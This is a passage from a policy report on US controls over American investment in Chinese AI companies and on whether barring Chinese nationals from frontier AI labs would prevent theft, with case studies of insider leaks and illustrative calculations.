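Finally, other countries may not follow. According to the Congressional Research Service, American business groups told policymakers that foreign firms could take whatever market share Americans give up in China. In January 2025 the European Commission asked member states to review, but not ban, their companies' investments in Chinese chips, AI and quantum technology. Advocates can point out that the Netherlands and Japan tightened their export rules on chipmaking equipment after the United States acted alone, but a machine that only a few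 companies make is far easier to control than money.

### The Treasury programme in force since January 2025

President Biden's August 2023 order led to the Outbound Investment Security Program, which took effect on 2 January 2025 and currently applies to China, including Hong Kong and Macau. The investor has to work out whether a deal is banned, reportable or neither. Officials do not approve individual deals or publish a list of forbidden companies.

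The U.S. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Rule* (2024) applies to "US persons", meaning American citizens and green-card holders anywhere in the world, companies organised under American law and their foreign branches, and anyone physically in the United States. Wei, the imagined Chinese researcher on a work visa, is therefore a US person when he invests his savings, even though he is a foreign person when his employer shows him controlled technology.

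The target must be a "covered foreign person". This usually means a company that works on the listed technologies and either has its headquarters or main place of business in China, is incorporated there, or is at least half owned by Chinese entities or individuals, wherever it is based. The term also covers some holding companies that get most of their revenue or profit, or do most of their spending, through such firms.

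The ownership test counts Chinese citizens unless they are also American citizens or green-card holders. If Wei left the lab to found an AI company in Oakland and kept half the shares, his company would count as Chinese under the rule's wording, and American funds might have to report their investments in it or stay out. Lian, a Chinese citizen with a green card, could found the same company without this problem.

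The rule defines an AI system broadly, as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set, along with any software that runs on one. What an investor must do depends on how much computing went into training the system, and on its purpose:

| System the Chinese company develops | American investment |
|---|---|
| Trained with more than 10^25 operations, or more than 10^24 on mainly biological data | Banned |
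| Designed only for military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use, or intended for it by the developer | Banned |
| Designed for such uses among others | Reported |
| Intended for cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing or controlling robots | Reported |
| Trained with more than 10^23 operations but below the ban's threshold | Reported |
| Anything else | No duty |

A deal in any of the "reported" rows is banned if the company is on certain government blacklists, including the Commerce Department's Entity List of firms that need a licence to receive American technology.

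The rule covers a loan only if it gives the lender something typical of ownership, such as a share of profits or the right to appoint directors. Convertible debt, which the investor can exchange for shares, counts when the investor buys it, and counts again on conversion if the investor bought it on or after 2 January 2025. Seizing pledged shares after a default may also count as a covered investment.

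The main exemptions are for:

- publicly traded shares and bonds, on any exchange and in any currency
- mutual funds and exchange-traded funds registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC)
- passive stakes of up to $2 million in a pooled fund, or larger ones if the fund promises in a contract not to use the money for covered deals
- shares that employees receive as pay
- buyouts that leave no Chinese ownership, provided the company is no longer a covered one
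- investments that an investor had already committed to make before the rule took effect

The exemptions for listed securities and funds do not apply if the investor gets more than a minority shareholder's usual protections. For example, buying 3% of Baidu on the stock exchange is exempt unless the buyer is promised a board seat. The Treasury can also exempt a deal it considers in the national interest.

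The Treasury expects investors to make "a reasonable and diligent inquiry", and it can treat those who don't as if they had known the facts. It announced its first penalty in October 2026. Amidi, the American parent of the start-up investor Plug and Play, paid $200,000 for failing to report its Chinese fund's legal investment of $92,478 in Noematrix, a Shanghai robotics company. Mondaq's *Treasury Issues First Penalty Under The Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026) gives the current maximum civil penalty as $377,700 or twice the value of the deal, whichever is greater.

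### One offer, worked through

Suppose a venture fund registered in Delaware can buy 4% of a private company in Hangzhou for $20 million. The company has built a general chatbot that uses 40 billion parameters, or weights, to process each token (a piece of text). It trained the chatbot on 15 trillion tokens.

1. The fund is organised under American law, so it is a US person.
2. The company has its headquarters in Hangzhou. It would still count as Chinese if its shares were issued by a parent in the Cayman Islands whose business was mainly in China.
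3. The fund would be buying shares in a private company, so the exemption for traded securities does not apply.
4. The fund estimates the training computation. A common rule of thumb multiplies six by the parameters used and by the tokens processed: 6 × 40 billion × 15 trillion, or 3.6 × 10^24 operations. That is above the reporting threshold and below the ban.
5. The fund checks the blacklists and asks who buys the product. It finds no listing and no military or police work.

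The fund may invest, but it has to file a report within 30 days of closing that names the company's directors and explains the commercial reasons for the deal. It also has to keep its records for ten years.

The deal would be illegal, whatever the model's size, if the company intended the chatbot for mass surveillance. If the company refused to disclose its training figures, the fund could not assume they were low, because the rule treats evasive answers as a warning sign.

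If the fund bought a convertible note today, it would only have to report the purchase. But if the company then trained a model with 100 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens, which takes about 1.8 × 10^25 operations, the fund could no longer legally convert the note into shares and would remain a lender.

If the company later listed in Hong Kong, however, the same fund could buy its shares on the exchange without reporting anything.

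### What Congress added, and what the Treasury wants

Until December 2025 the programme rested only on the president's emergency powers. Congress then gave it a statutory basis through the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act, part of the defence act for fiscal year 2026. The law runs for seven years. It adds Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro to the countries covered, and supercomputing and hypersonic systems to the technologies.

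It also lets the Treasury cover companies under Chinese direction or control even if they are less than half Chinese-owned. The Treasury may publish a database of covered companies but does not have to. Congress authorised $150 million a year for the programme in fiscal years 2026 and 2027, according to Seward & Kissel's *Congress Passes Expanded Outbound Investment Controls and Broader Sanctions Authorities*.

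The law leaves most details to the Treasury, which must issue final rules by 13 March 2027. The department published its proposal in October 2026 and is taking comments until 7 December. The existing rule applies until a final one takes effect, and the new one would not apply to earlier deals.

The proposal would replace the rules in the table above with a ban on covered American investments in any Chinese company that develops an AI system, whatever its size or purpose. The text uses "super intelligence" for AI, as a September 2026 executive order requires agencies to do. The Treasury explained that "no single measure, benchmark, or threshold is currently sufficient to distinguish advanced models", according to Holland & Knight's *No Quantum Of Solace* (2026).

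Congress did not require a flat ban on American investment in Chinese AI firms. National Law Review's *US Treasury's COINS Act Proposal Would Broaden AI Investment Prohibitions* (2026) points out that the statute lets the Treasury set technical thresholds for both banned and reportable AI deals. Setting those thresholds is difficult because developers can now get strong results from much less training computation than they once needed. But a flat ban would treat a maker of warehouse robots like a frontier developer, and it would end the reports that officials now use to see which Chinese AI firms Americans are funding.

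The proposal would also widen the definition of a developer to include any company that "enhances or extends the capability" of somebody else's model, for instance by building an agent (software that uses the model to carry out tasks) on top of it. This could affect deals like the one in 2025 in which the American fund Benchmark led a $75 million round in Manus, an AI agent company with Chinese founders (Foreign Investment Watch, 2025). Manus built its agent largely on other companies' models. Under the current rule, a company in that position can argue that it does not develop an AI system. Under the proposal, it could no longer argue this.

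Lawyers at Holland & Knight read the rule's exemption for deals of up to $50,000 as covering only reportable deals, and no AI deal would be reportable any more. On that reading, the rule would apply to small AI deals too, although KSAT reported that it would apply only above $50,000.

The exemptions for listed securities would survive almost unchanged. Congress wrote a similar exemption into the act, so the Treasury could not easily abolish the exemption by regulation. People who want to restrict Americans' holdings of Alibaba or Baidu shares have to use other laws.

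### Trading bans and the Pentagon's list

The strongest existing restriction on listed Chinese shares is a trading ban that President Trump issued in November 2020 under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. This law lets a president restrict dealings with foreigners after declaring an emergency over an unusual threat from abroad. President Biden's June 2021 version of the ban forbids Americans to buy or sell the publicly traded securities of companies that the Treasury names for working in China's defence or surveillance technology sectors, but gives existing holders a year to sell.

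The ban already covers some AI firms. In December 2021 the Treasury extended it to SenseTime, a facial-recognition company, days before its planned share sale in Hong Kong. SenseTime postponed the sale, excluded American investors and went ahead later that month.

A February 2025 White House memorandum listed this ban among the powers the administration might use to further restrict American investment in China, according to Mondaq's *Treasury's New Outbound Investment Security Program Rule* (2025). As of early December 2026, the Treasury is not known to have extended it to Alibaba, Baidu or China's other large developers of general-purpose models.

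Congress created the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies in Section 1260H of the defence act for fiscal year 2021, which requires the Secretary of Defense to name such companies if they operate in the United States. The list is often mistaken for a trading ban. A company qualifies if the Chinese military owns or controls it, or if it contributes to China's defence industry through military-civil fusion. The law's definition of a contributor, as quoted by the D.C. Circuit (2026) in a case about the drone maker DJI, includes firms "knowingly receiving assistance from the Government of China" through certain science and technology programmes. This definition can cover many companies with no military customers.

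The June 2026 update raised the number of names to 188. Mondaq's *U.S. Department Of War Expands Section 1260H List* (2026) explains that Americans may generally still do business with listed firms. The Pentagon, however, cannot contract with them or with companies whose lobbyists also represent them. Holland & Knight (2026) adds that a listing makes the Treasury's trading ban more likely. The October proposal would make the list restrict investment directly, by banning deals with listed firms and their affiliates that would otherwise only need to be reported. This would change little for AI, where every deal would already be banned, but it would matter for chipmakers.

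### Delisting and share sales

Delisting removes a company's shares from an American exchange. It is weaker than a trading ban because Americans could still buy the shares of companies that are also listed abroad, such as Alibaba, which trades in Hong Kong.

Delisting is possible under the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act of 2020, which requires the SEC to stop American trading in a company if American inspectors cannot examine its auditor for two years in a row (originally three). Beijing agreed to inspections in August 2022, and that December American regulators said they had obtained full access. The threat of delisting would return if China withdrew that access.

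Some lawmakers want to delist companies for security reasons instead. In May 2025 Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, and Senator Rick Scott asked the SEC to delist 25 Chinese companies, including Alibaba and Baidu, citing military links. The SEC is not known to have done so. It would need legal grounds, which the audit law does not provide while inspections continue, but Congress could pass a law that does.

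Moolenaar has also pressed banks that underwrite share sales. Underwriters help a company raise new money by finding buyers for its shares, and often by briefly buying the shares themselves. In April 2025 he urged JPMorgan and Bank of America to withdraw from the Hong Kong listing of CATL, a battery maker on the Pentagon's list. Both banks stayed on, and he later subpoenaed their records.

The Treasury's proposal, by contrast, would let American underwriters hold shares temporarily during an initial public offering, according to Akin's *Treasury Proposes To Significantly Expand Prohibitions On US Outbound Investment* (2026). An American bank could therefore help a Chinese AI developer sell shares to the public while American venture funds were barred from investing in it privately. This exception fits a policy meant to deny Chinese firms American advice and contacts, although a bank preparing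 a listing provides plenty of both. It is hard to reconcile with the view that Americans should not finance Chinese AI.

### Sanctions over copied models

In July 2026, days after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions that would punish particular conduct. He told Fox Business that officials were finding "watermarks" of American models on many Chinese ones, MeriTalk reported. He later wrote that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for covert, industrial-scale distillation that amounted to theft, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

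Full sanctions would freeze a company's American assets and stop Americans trading its shares. An Entity List designation is milder, but the current investment rule bans covered deals with firms on that list, so officials could cut off private American investment in Moonshot without sanctioning it.

China's Commerce Ministry rejected the accusation and said distillation was common in both countries, according to a summary of its *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026). By November the Treasury had not sanctioned anyone over the accusation.

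Bessent has several possible legal grounds for sanctions. A law signed in January 2023 provides for sanctions on foreigners who steal significant American trade secrets, but officials would have to show that distillation is theft of a secret and not just a breach of the seller's terms. The COINS Act also authorises sanctions on certain companies tied to China. The emergency-powers law exempts "informational materials", and a developer could argue that this covers published model weights. That exemption would not protect the sale of the developer's shares.

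### Senator Hawley's bill

The broadest proposal is the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act, which Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced in January 2025, shortly after DeepSeek released its R1 model. It would bar American companies from investing in Chinese AI development and from doing AI research in China or with Chinese companies. It would also ban imports of AI technology from China and exports to it.

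The Senate sent the bill to committee, which is not known to have voted on it. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Lawmakers chose the narrower COINS Act instead. They had also considered reviewing outbound deals case by case and sanctioning named companies.

The Treasury's proposal needs no new law and would now achieve much of what Hawley wanted on private investment. His bill would go much further on research. It could stop an American lab from writing a paper with a Chinese company even if no money changed hands.

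### Chinese money in American labs

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies chaired by the Treasury, runs an older system that screens investment coming into the country. It reviews deals that could give a foreign investor control of an American business. A 2018 law extended its reviews to some smaller stakes in companies with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. CFIUS can impose conditions on a deal, and the president can block or undo one.

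If a Chinese fund wanted to buy 3% of a frontier lab, the committee's power to review the deal would depend mainly on the rights that came with the shares. It could review the deal if the fund would get a board or observer seat, access to unpublished technical information, or a say in decisions about the technology. It normally could not review a purely passive stake of that size.

CFIUS uses yet another definition of who is foreign. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke notes that it treats an American-registered company as foreign if foreign nationals control it. Its rules also count green-card holders as foreign nationals, so Lian, who is a US person when she invests in China, is a foreign national when she invests in a California lab.

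Enforcement can be slow. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Chinese company Suirui to sell Jupiter Systems, an American video display maker it had owned for years. The government later went to court, alleging that Suirui had missed a deadline to explain how it would comply, according to National Law Review.

The February 2025 memorandum promised to use CFIUS to keep investors linked to China out of American technology. It also proposed restricting foreign adversaries' access to American talent in sensitive fields, especially AI, which is close to the proposals about lab staff. It promised faster reviews for investors from friendly countries if they avoid partnering with America's adversaries. In February 2026 the Treasury asked for comments on such a fast track in its *Request for Information Pertaining to the CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026). If officials enforce the condition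 strictly, a Gulf fund that owns stakes in both American and Chinese AI companies may have to choose between them.

### What the courts have allowed

American courts have mostly accepted the government's power to restrict investment in China, but they have been stricter about how officials decide that a particular company is dangerous.

The Pentagon first lost in court in 2021, under an older law that tied its list directly to Trump's trading ban. It had named Xiaomi, a smartphone maker, relying mainly on the company's investment in 5G and AI and on a government award to its founder. In March Judge Rudolph Contreras blocked the listing, finding that this was not substantial evidence of a link to the Chinese military. In May he did the same for Luokung, a mapping company whose shares traded on Nasdaq. The government dropped both companies from the list. Biden's June 2021 order made the trading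 ban easier to defend, because the Treasury now has to show that a company works in a particular sector, not that the military controls or is affiliated with it.

Hesai, a Shanghai company that makes laser sensors for cars, challenged its place on the current Pentagon list and lost in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (*Hesai Technology Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense*). On 18 August 2026 the D.C. Circuit (2026) reversed that decision. According to the company's statement in Global Times' *Hesai wins a legal challenge to DOD's 'Chinese military company' designation* (2026), the court held that the Pentagon had violated the constitutional right to due process by giving Hesai no notice, no evidence and no chance to respond.

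Hesai's victory was partial because the judges left it on the list while the Pentagon reconsiders. The Pentagon can keep the listing if it shows the company the unclassified evidence and hears its answer. Four days earlier, the same court ordered a new review of DJI's listing and also left it in force, according to Tom's Hardware's *DJI scores a win in fight against US ban*.

On 7 August, in *WuXi AppTec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled against the Pentagon and in favor of WuXi AppTec, a Chinese drug-services company. He compared the listing to a scarlet letter. According to Bureaucracy Times' *The Pentagon Mistook a Fund's Portfolio for a Company's Owner* (2026), the department had confused the share of a fund's money invested in WuXi with the share of WuXi that the fund owned. These can be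 very different, since a small fund can put a tenth of its money into a large company and own almost none of it. The Pentagon removed WuXi from the list in November.

Alibaba and Baidu could use these rulings to demand the evidence against them, but the rulings do not threaten the Treasury's investment programme in the same way, because it names no Chinese company and now has a statutory basis. HSF Kramer's *Codifying the Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026) traces the change from the emergency powers that Biden's order relied on.

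That could change if the Treasury starts naming firms. Under the proposal, the department would expect investors to consider any warning it gives that a target may be working on covered technology, and Congress has authorised the public database. A company that lost investors because it was listed there could argue, as Hesai did, that officials should have shown it the evidence first.

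## Whether a nationality bar would stop the theft

Supporters and critics of a bar on Chinese nationals both want to keep frontier labs' know-how from Beijing, but they disagree about whether a bar would work. A bar can affect only leaks through Chinese employees, and rivals get much of their information in other ways.

### How know-how leaves a lab

| Route | What a bar on Chinese nationals would change |
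|---|---|
| An employee copies files or explains a method to a foreign contact | Blocks it if the employee is a Chinese national whom the rule covers |
| Hackers break into the lab's systems | Nothing, unless they need help from a Chinese employee |
| An employee leaves for a Chinese company | Chinese nationals would have no secrets to take; other staff could still go |
| An employee leaves for an American rival | Very little |
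| Researchers talk at parties and conferences | Fewer Chinese nationals would know the secrets, but they could still hear them from others |
| The lab publishes its methods | Nothing |
| A rival trains a model on the lab's outputs (distillation) | Nothing |

Hackers can steal from a lab without working there. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system the year before and taken details of its technology from staff discussions. The company's executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no link to a foreign government.

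Employees of any nationality can carry secrets to China by changing jobs. Peter Kisang Kim, an engineer at the chipmaker Broadcom, took trade secrets before leaving and consulted them while working for a China-based start-up. He received eight months in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Broadcom Engineer Sentenced To Eight Months In Prison*.

The bar would therefore matter mainly for leaks by insiders. Two recent cases show what those can look like.

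### Linwei Ding at Google

Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, moved to the United States in 2010 for a master's degree and joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. From May 2022, he uploaded confidential files to his personal Google Cloud account for about a year. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*, he took more than 2,000 pages describing Google's custom AI chips, the network cards that link them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. The government classed 105 of the documents as trade secrets, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm*. The secrets concerned the machines that train AI models, not model weights.

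Ding wanted to use the files in business. Rongshu, a young Chinese company, offered him a job as chief technology officer, and in 2023 he founded his own company in China, Zhisuan. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. He also applied to a government-backed talent programme in Shanghai. He did not tell Google about either company, and prosecutors said an intern used his Google badge to make it seem he was at the office while he was promoting Zhisuan in China, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*.

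His lawyers argued that many Google employees and contractors could see the same documents and that nobody had shown he used them commercially, according to Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026). But in January 2026 a jury convicted him on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage, which requires intending to benefit a foreign government or knowing that the theft would do so.

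On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven espionage convictions but left the trade-secret convictions in place, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He found too little evidence that Ding, while copying the files, knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit. Ding applied to the Shanghai programme months after the copying ended. The judge considered the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

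On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a day less than 12 months in prison. The sentencing guidelines suggested no more than six months, which Chhabria thought too lenient, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. Ding must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that the State Department sanctioned his business network in October and that he is appealing. The sanctions cover five Chinese entities, according to *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026).

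A bar that exempts permanent residents, as the bills on the national laboratories do, would not have covered Ding when he began copying files in 2022, because he had become a lawful permanent resident the year before. It might have kept Google from hiring him in 2019, but Google could have hired him two years later. Only a ban without that exemption, like the one Republican senators requested in January 2026, would have kept him out the whole time.

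Ding's conduct gave Google several warning signs unrelated to his citizenship. He uploaded confidential files to a personal account for a year, ran another company, and appeared to be in the office while he was abroad. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former Defense Department official who tracks Chinese economic espionage, told The Wire China that other cases had similar features but that Ding had acted more blatantly.

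Prosecutors presented Ding as an ambitious founder, not as someone officials had threatened, so the trial provides little evidence about the coercion of relatives.

### Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI

OpenAI's counter-surveillance team found the recorder during a routine sweep on 30 September 2026, hidden with toilet paper behind the conference-room television, according to *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device* (Forlini, 2026). Prosecutors say Alfozan, the Saudi engineer arrested on 9 October, put it there on 28 September.

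The employee had no authority to use the room. It had no camera, but other cameras had recorded him nearby nearly a dozen times that month. OpenAI then installed a camera inside, which filmed him checking behind the television. He also left a bag in another room with his wallet, his identification and a similar recorder, according to Tucker (2026), in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device*.

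Prosecutors charged him with intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. The indictment of 27 October does not accuse him of stealing trade secrets or economic espionage, according to Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* (2026). OpenAI has said it has no indication that he improperly accessed or took model weights, source code or customer data.

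The evidence about his motives is mixed. Prosecutors say he recorded dozens of meetings in September, including at least one between OpenAI and representatives of a foreign government, and was in touch with the Saudi communications minister, according to Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*. CBS News reported that a member of the Saudi royal family had urged him to come home and join an AI initiative, and that he was due to fly to Riyadh on a one-way ticket three days after his arrest. His lawyers describe him as an over-curious tinkerer and say the government has no evidence that he worked for Saudi intelligence.

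In November prosecutors acknowledged that they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. But one of them told the court that investigators had found trade-secret material on his computer. On 24 November Judge Alex Tse agreed to release him on a $1 million bond, saying "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. Alfozan has pleaded not guilty. His trial is due to start on 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to ask for a delay.

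Of the proposed nationality rules, only a citizens-only policy would have covered him, and he had already applied for citizenship. OpenAI caught him by searching the room and checking its cameras, methods that work on staff of any nationality.

Countries other than China also have a reason to steal AI technology. Chris McGuire, who worked on the Biden administration's National Security Council, told Infobae that AI is too powerful for other countries to ignore and that theft is the quickest and cheapest way for them to catch up.

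### Secrets that go to American rivals

Employees also take secrets to other American companies. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer on Google's self-driving car project who is not a Chinese national, took trade secrets before joining Uber. The judge called it the biggest trade-secret crime he had ever seen and sentenced him to 18 months, one and a half times Ding's term, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. Levandowski never served the sentence because President Trump pardoned him in January 2021.

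Frontier labs have made similar accusations against one another. In 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI accused Xuechen Li, one of its early engineers, of copying secrets to his own storage before leaving for OpenAI. A judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI there, according to CCN's *Elon Musk*. In June 2026 a judge dismissed xAI's separate suit against OpenAI, finding that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to take anything, or that he disclosed xAI's secrets while OpenAI was recruiting him, according to Reuters' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI*.

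Apple and OpenAI are suing each other. Apple alleges that former employees helped OpenAI obtain confidential hardware designs. OpenAI alleges that an employee who worked there for six months moved more than 100 confidential files to personal accounts and then returned to Apple. *Apple vs OpenAI* (2026) notes that neither side has proved its claims, and the trial is set for July 2027.

Advocates of a bar can fairly answer that a secret that moves from one California company to another hasn't reached Beijing. But more people then know it, including some at a company whose security may be weaker. These cases also show that money and career prospects are enough to make people copy files, even when no foreign government is involved.

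### What the counts of espionage cases can show

The best-known public list of cases is the *Survey of Chinese Espionage in the United States Since 2000*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The 2023 edition contains 224 incidents. Chinese military or government employees were directly involved in 49% of them and private Chinese citizens in 41%. The other 10% involved people who were not Chinese, usually Americans whom Chinese officials had recruited.

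Nine in ten incidents involved Chinese citizens or officials, which seems to support a bar. But 46% of the incidents involved hacking, mostly by people linked to the Chinese state, and a hiring rule would not have stopped the many hackers who didn't need a job at an American company.

Another limit of the survey is that it estimates how many known spies were Chinese, when a lab needs to know how many of its Chinese employees are spies. The 41% comes to about 92 incidents in more than two decades, or roughly four a year, in a country where hundreds of thousands of Chinese citizens live. Even if the real number were many times higher, the great majority of those citizens would have had nothing to do with espionage.

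All such counts depend on what investigators found and where they looked. The China Initiative directed prosecutors to look for China cases, and no similar campaign targeted thieves working for France or Saudi Arabia, which probably raises the Chinese share of known cases. But secrets passed on in conversation leave little evidence, so the CSIS list probably misses many of the leaks that advocates of a bar fear most. It also leaves out attempts to smuggle controlled goods and more than 1,200 lawsuits by American companies over intellectual property.

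Who is counted also depends on the legal label. A list of economic espionage convictions compiled in February 2026 would have included Ding, but one compiled in September would not, although his conduct was the same.

### A worked example with invented numbers

No lab publishes how many spies it has caught, and none can know how many it has missed, so all the numbers in this example are invented to show how the reasoning works.

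Suppose a lab employs 5,000 people, of whom 1,000 are Chinese nationals, and that four of the Chinese nationals and one of the other employees are passing secrets to China. A Chinese national at this lab is 16 times as likely to be a spy as an employee of another nationality (4 in 1,000, compared with 1 in 4,000). If the lab dismisses all 1,000 Chinese nationals, it removes four spies and 996 innocent people, or 249 innocent people for each spy. One spy still works there.

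| Assumption | Spies removed | Innocent people removed | Innocent people per spy removed | Spies remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four of the five spies are Chinese nationals | 4 | 996 | 249 | 1 |
| Two of the five are | 2 | 998 | 499 | 3 |
| All five are | 5 | 995 | 199 | 0 |
| Coercion is ten times as common: 40 Chinese nationals and one other person are spies | 40 | 960 | 24 | 1 |
| As in the first row, but the bar exempts green-card holders, who are half of the Chinese nationals and half of the spies among them | 2 | 498 | 249 | 3 |
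| As in the first row, but China then recruits two other employees | 4 | 996 | 249 | 3 |

The number of innocent people a nationality bar would exclude for each spy depends mostly on how common spying is among the labs' Chinese employees. The bar is very imprecise if officials in China pressure a few in every thousand, but looks much more reasonable if they pressure one in 25. No published evidence shows which is closer to the truth.

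Narrowing the bar would reduce the disruption more than it would improve the ratio of spies to innocent people. Suppose 20 Chinese nationals are among the few people who can move the model's weights, and spying is as common among them as among the lab's other Chinese employees. Barring them from that job would still affect 249 innocent people for each spy, on average. But the lab would only have to move 20 people to other work, and a spy in that job could do the most damage. Chinese intelligence would also have more reason to pressure those 20 than a billing engineer, so there would probably be fewer innocent people per spy. The case for a nationality rule is therefore much stronger for jobs with custody of the weights than for the whole company.

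Individual vetting would also miss some spies and refuse some innocent people. Suppose the lab vets all 5,000 employees for sensitive work, and the checks catch half of the spies but wrongly refuse 5% of everyone else. On average, the lab would catch 2.5 spies and refuse about 250 innocent people, or 100 for each spy caught. The other 2.5 spies would remain, compared with one under the bar. If the checks caught only a tenth of the spies, the lab would refuse 500 innocent people for each spy caught, and 4.5 spies would remain. On these numbers, vetting would affect fewer innocent people per spy caught than the bar only if it caught more than about one spy in five.

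Advocates of a bar are right to concentrate on whether vetting can detect coercion, because the comparison between vetting and a bar depends heavily on it. But an employee wrongly refused by vetting could often keep a less sensitive job, while under a company-wide bar all 996 innocent people would lose their jobs.

### One theft could outweigh many lost hires

Supporters of a bar object that counting innocent people per spy ignores how much damage one spy can do. Suppose that each of the four Chinese spies has a 10% chance each year of stealing something worth $10 billion, the cost of the model in Harris and Harris's hypothetical theft. Removing the four would save an average of $4 billion a year, or about $4 million for each of the 996 innocent people. On these assumptions, the bar pays off if losing an innocent employee costs less than $4 million a year.

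OpenAI paid Alfozan, a mid-level employee, $385,000 a year and gave him $2.2 million in shares when he joined. By that measure, most of the lost employees would be worth less than $4 million a year to the lab. But if spying were a tenth as common, the break-even figure would fall to about $400,000 a year, and the lab might well lose more than it saved. A leading researcher could be worth far more than either figure.

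The objection is strongest for theft of the weights. But few employees in a well-run lab can access them, so the danger is a better reason to impose strict rules on those few than to dismiss everyone else. It supports a wider bar only if ordinary research staff know methods worth almost as much as the weights, as Harris and Harris's sources say they do.

### Recruiting someone else

Critics answer that an intelligence service that loses one source will look for another. Foreign governments also recruit American citizens. Ahmad Abouammo, a US citizen who managed media partnerships for Twitter in the Middle East, took bribes to pass private information about users to Saudi officials. A jury convicted him on six counts, according to SAN's *Former Twitter worker found guilty of spying for Saudi Arabia*.

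Prosecutors say that Chinese intelligence recruits in a similar way. They charged two Chinese nationals, Yuance Chen and Liren Lai, with acting as unregistered agents of the Chinese government (U.S. Department of Justice, *Justice Department Charges Two Individuals With Acting As Agents*). The Daily Beast reported that the pair allegedly tried to recruit members of the US Navy. Chen is a permanent resident, so a bar that exempts green-card holders would not cover him either.

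In November 2025 prosecutors charged two U.S. citizens and two Chinese nationals with conspiring to export Nvidia's AI chips to China illegally, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025). The case concerned hardware, not a lab's secrets, but it shows that people without Chinese citizenship may be willing to help with such schemes for money.

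Replacing a source is difficult, though. An intelligence officer cannot threaten the family of an engineer from Ohio who has no relatives in China. The officer would have to offer money or find a grievance, and every approach carries the risk that the engineer will call the FBI. Even a determined service would probably fail to replace some spies, so a bar would do some good. In the last row of the table, two replacements cut the bar's benefit in half, and four would cancel it.

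### Evidence that would settle the matter

Much of the missing information already exists in the files of labs and intelligence agencies, or would not be hard to collect.

- **How often officials apply pressure.** An independent group could survey Chinese nationals at several labs anonymously and ask whether anyone had pressed them or their relatives for information. A rate of one in 25 would greatly strengthen the case for a bar, and a rate of one in several thousand would greatly weaken it. Some people would be afraid to answer honestly, so the survey would probably find too few cases.
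- **Who leaks.** The labs and the FBI could publish totals of confirmed insider cases, with each person's citizenship, immigration status, motive and the recipient of the secrets. The status would show how much a green-card exemption weakens a bar. The figures would also need to include how many people of each nationality work in sensitive jobs, or nobody could calculate a rate.
- **Whether vetting works.** Labs could test their checks on volunteers who act out the behaviour of a pressured employee, some of whom leave almost no trace. The share whom reviewers catch would replace the invented detection rates above.
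- **Which routes matter most.** The intelligence agencies could estimate how much Chinese developers have gained from insiders compared with hacking, distillation and published research. If insiders account for little of it, even a perfectly enforced bar would barely slow China down.

Investigators could test the effect of the restriction at the three nuclear weapons laboratories by comparing security incidents there with those at the Energy Department's other 14 laboratories, before and after the change. But known cases are so rare that a clear difference might take many years to appear, and the weapons laboratories already had tighter security.

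## How much talent would be lost, and where it would go

Frontier labs would lose some of their researchers under a nationality bar. Outsiders cannot count these people directly, because no frontier lab publishes its employees' citizenship. The usual substitute is to count researchers whose papers are accepted by the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), a leading AI conference that rejects about three-quarters of submissions.

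### What the counts show

MacroPolo, the think tank whose 38% figure Mahmood cited to Congress, began the series with the 2019 conference. For 2022, it picked 186 accepted papers at random and looked up all 867 authors on LinkedIn and personal websites to record where each had studied and where each worked. Its *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* gives a margin of error of 7%. MacroPolo published the results in *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) and closed in 2025. Some further figures from both rounds come from *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) and KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*.

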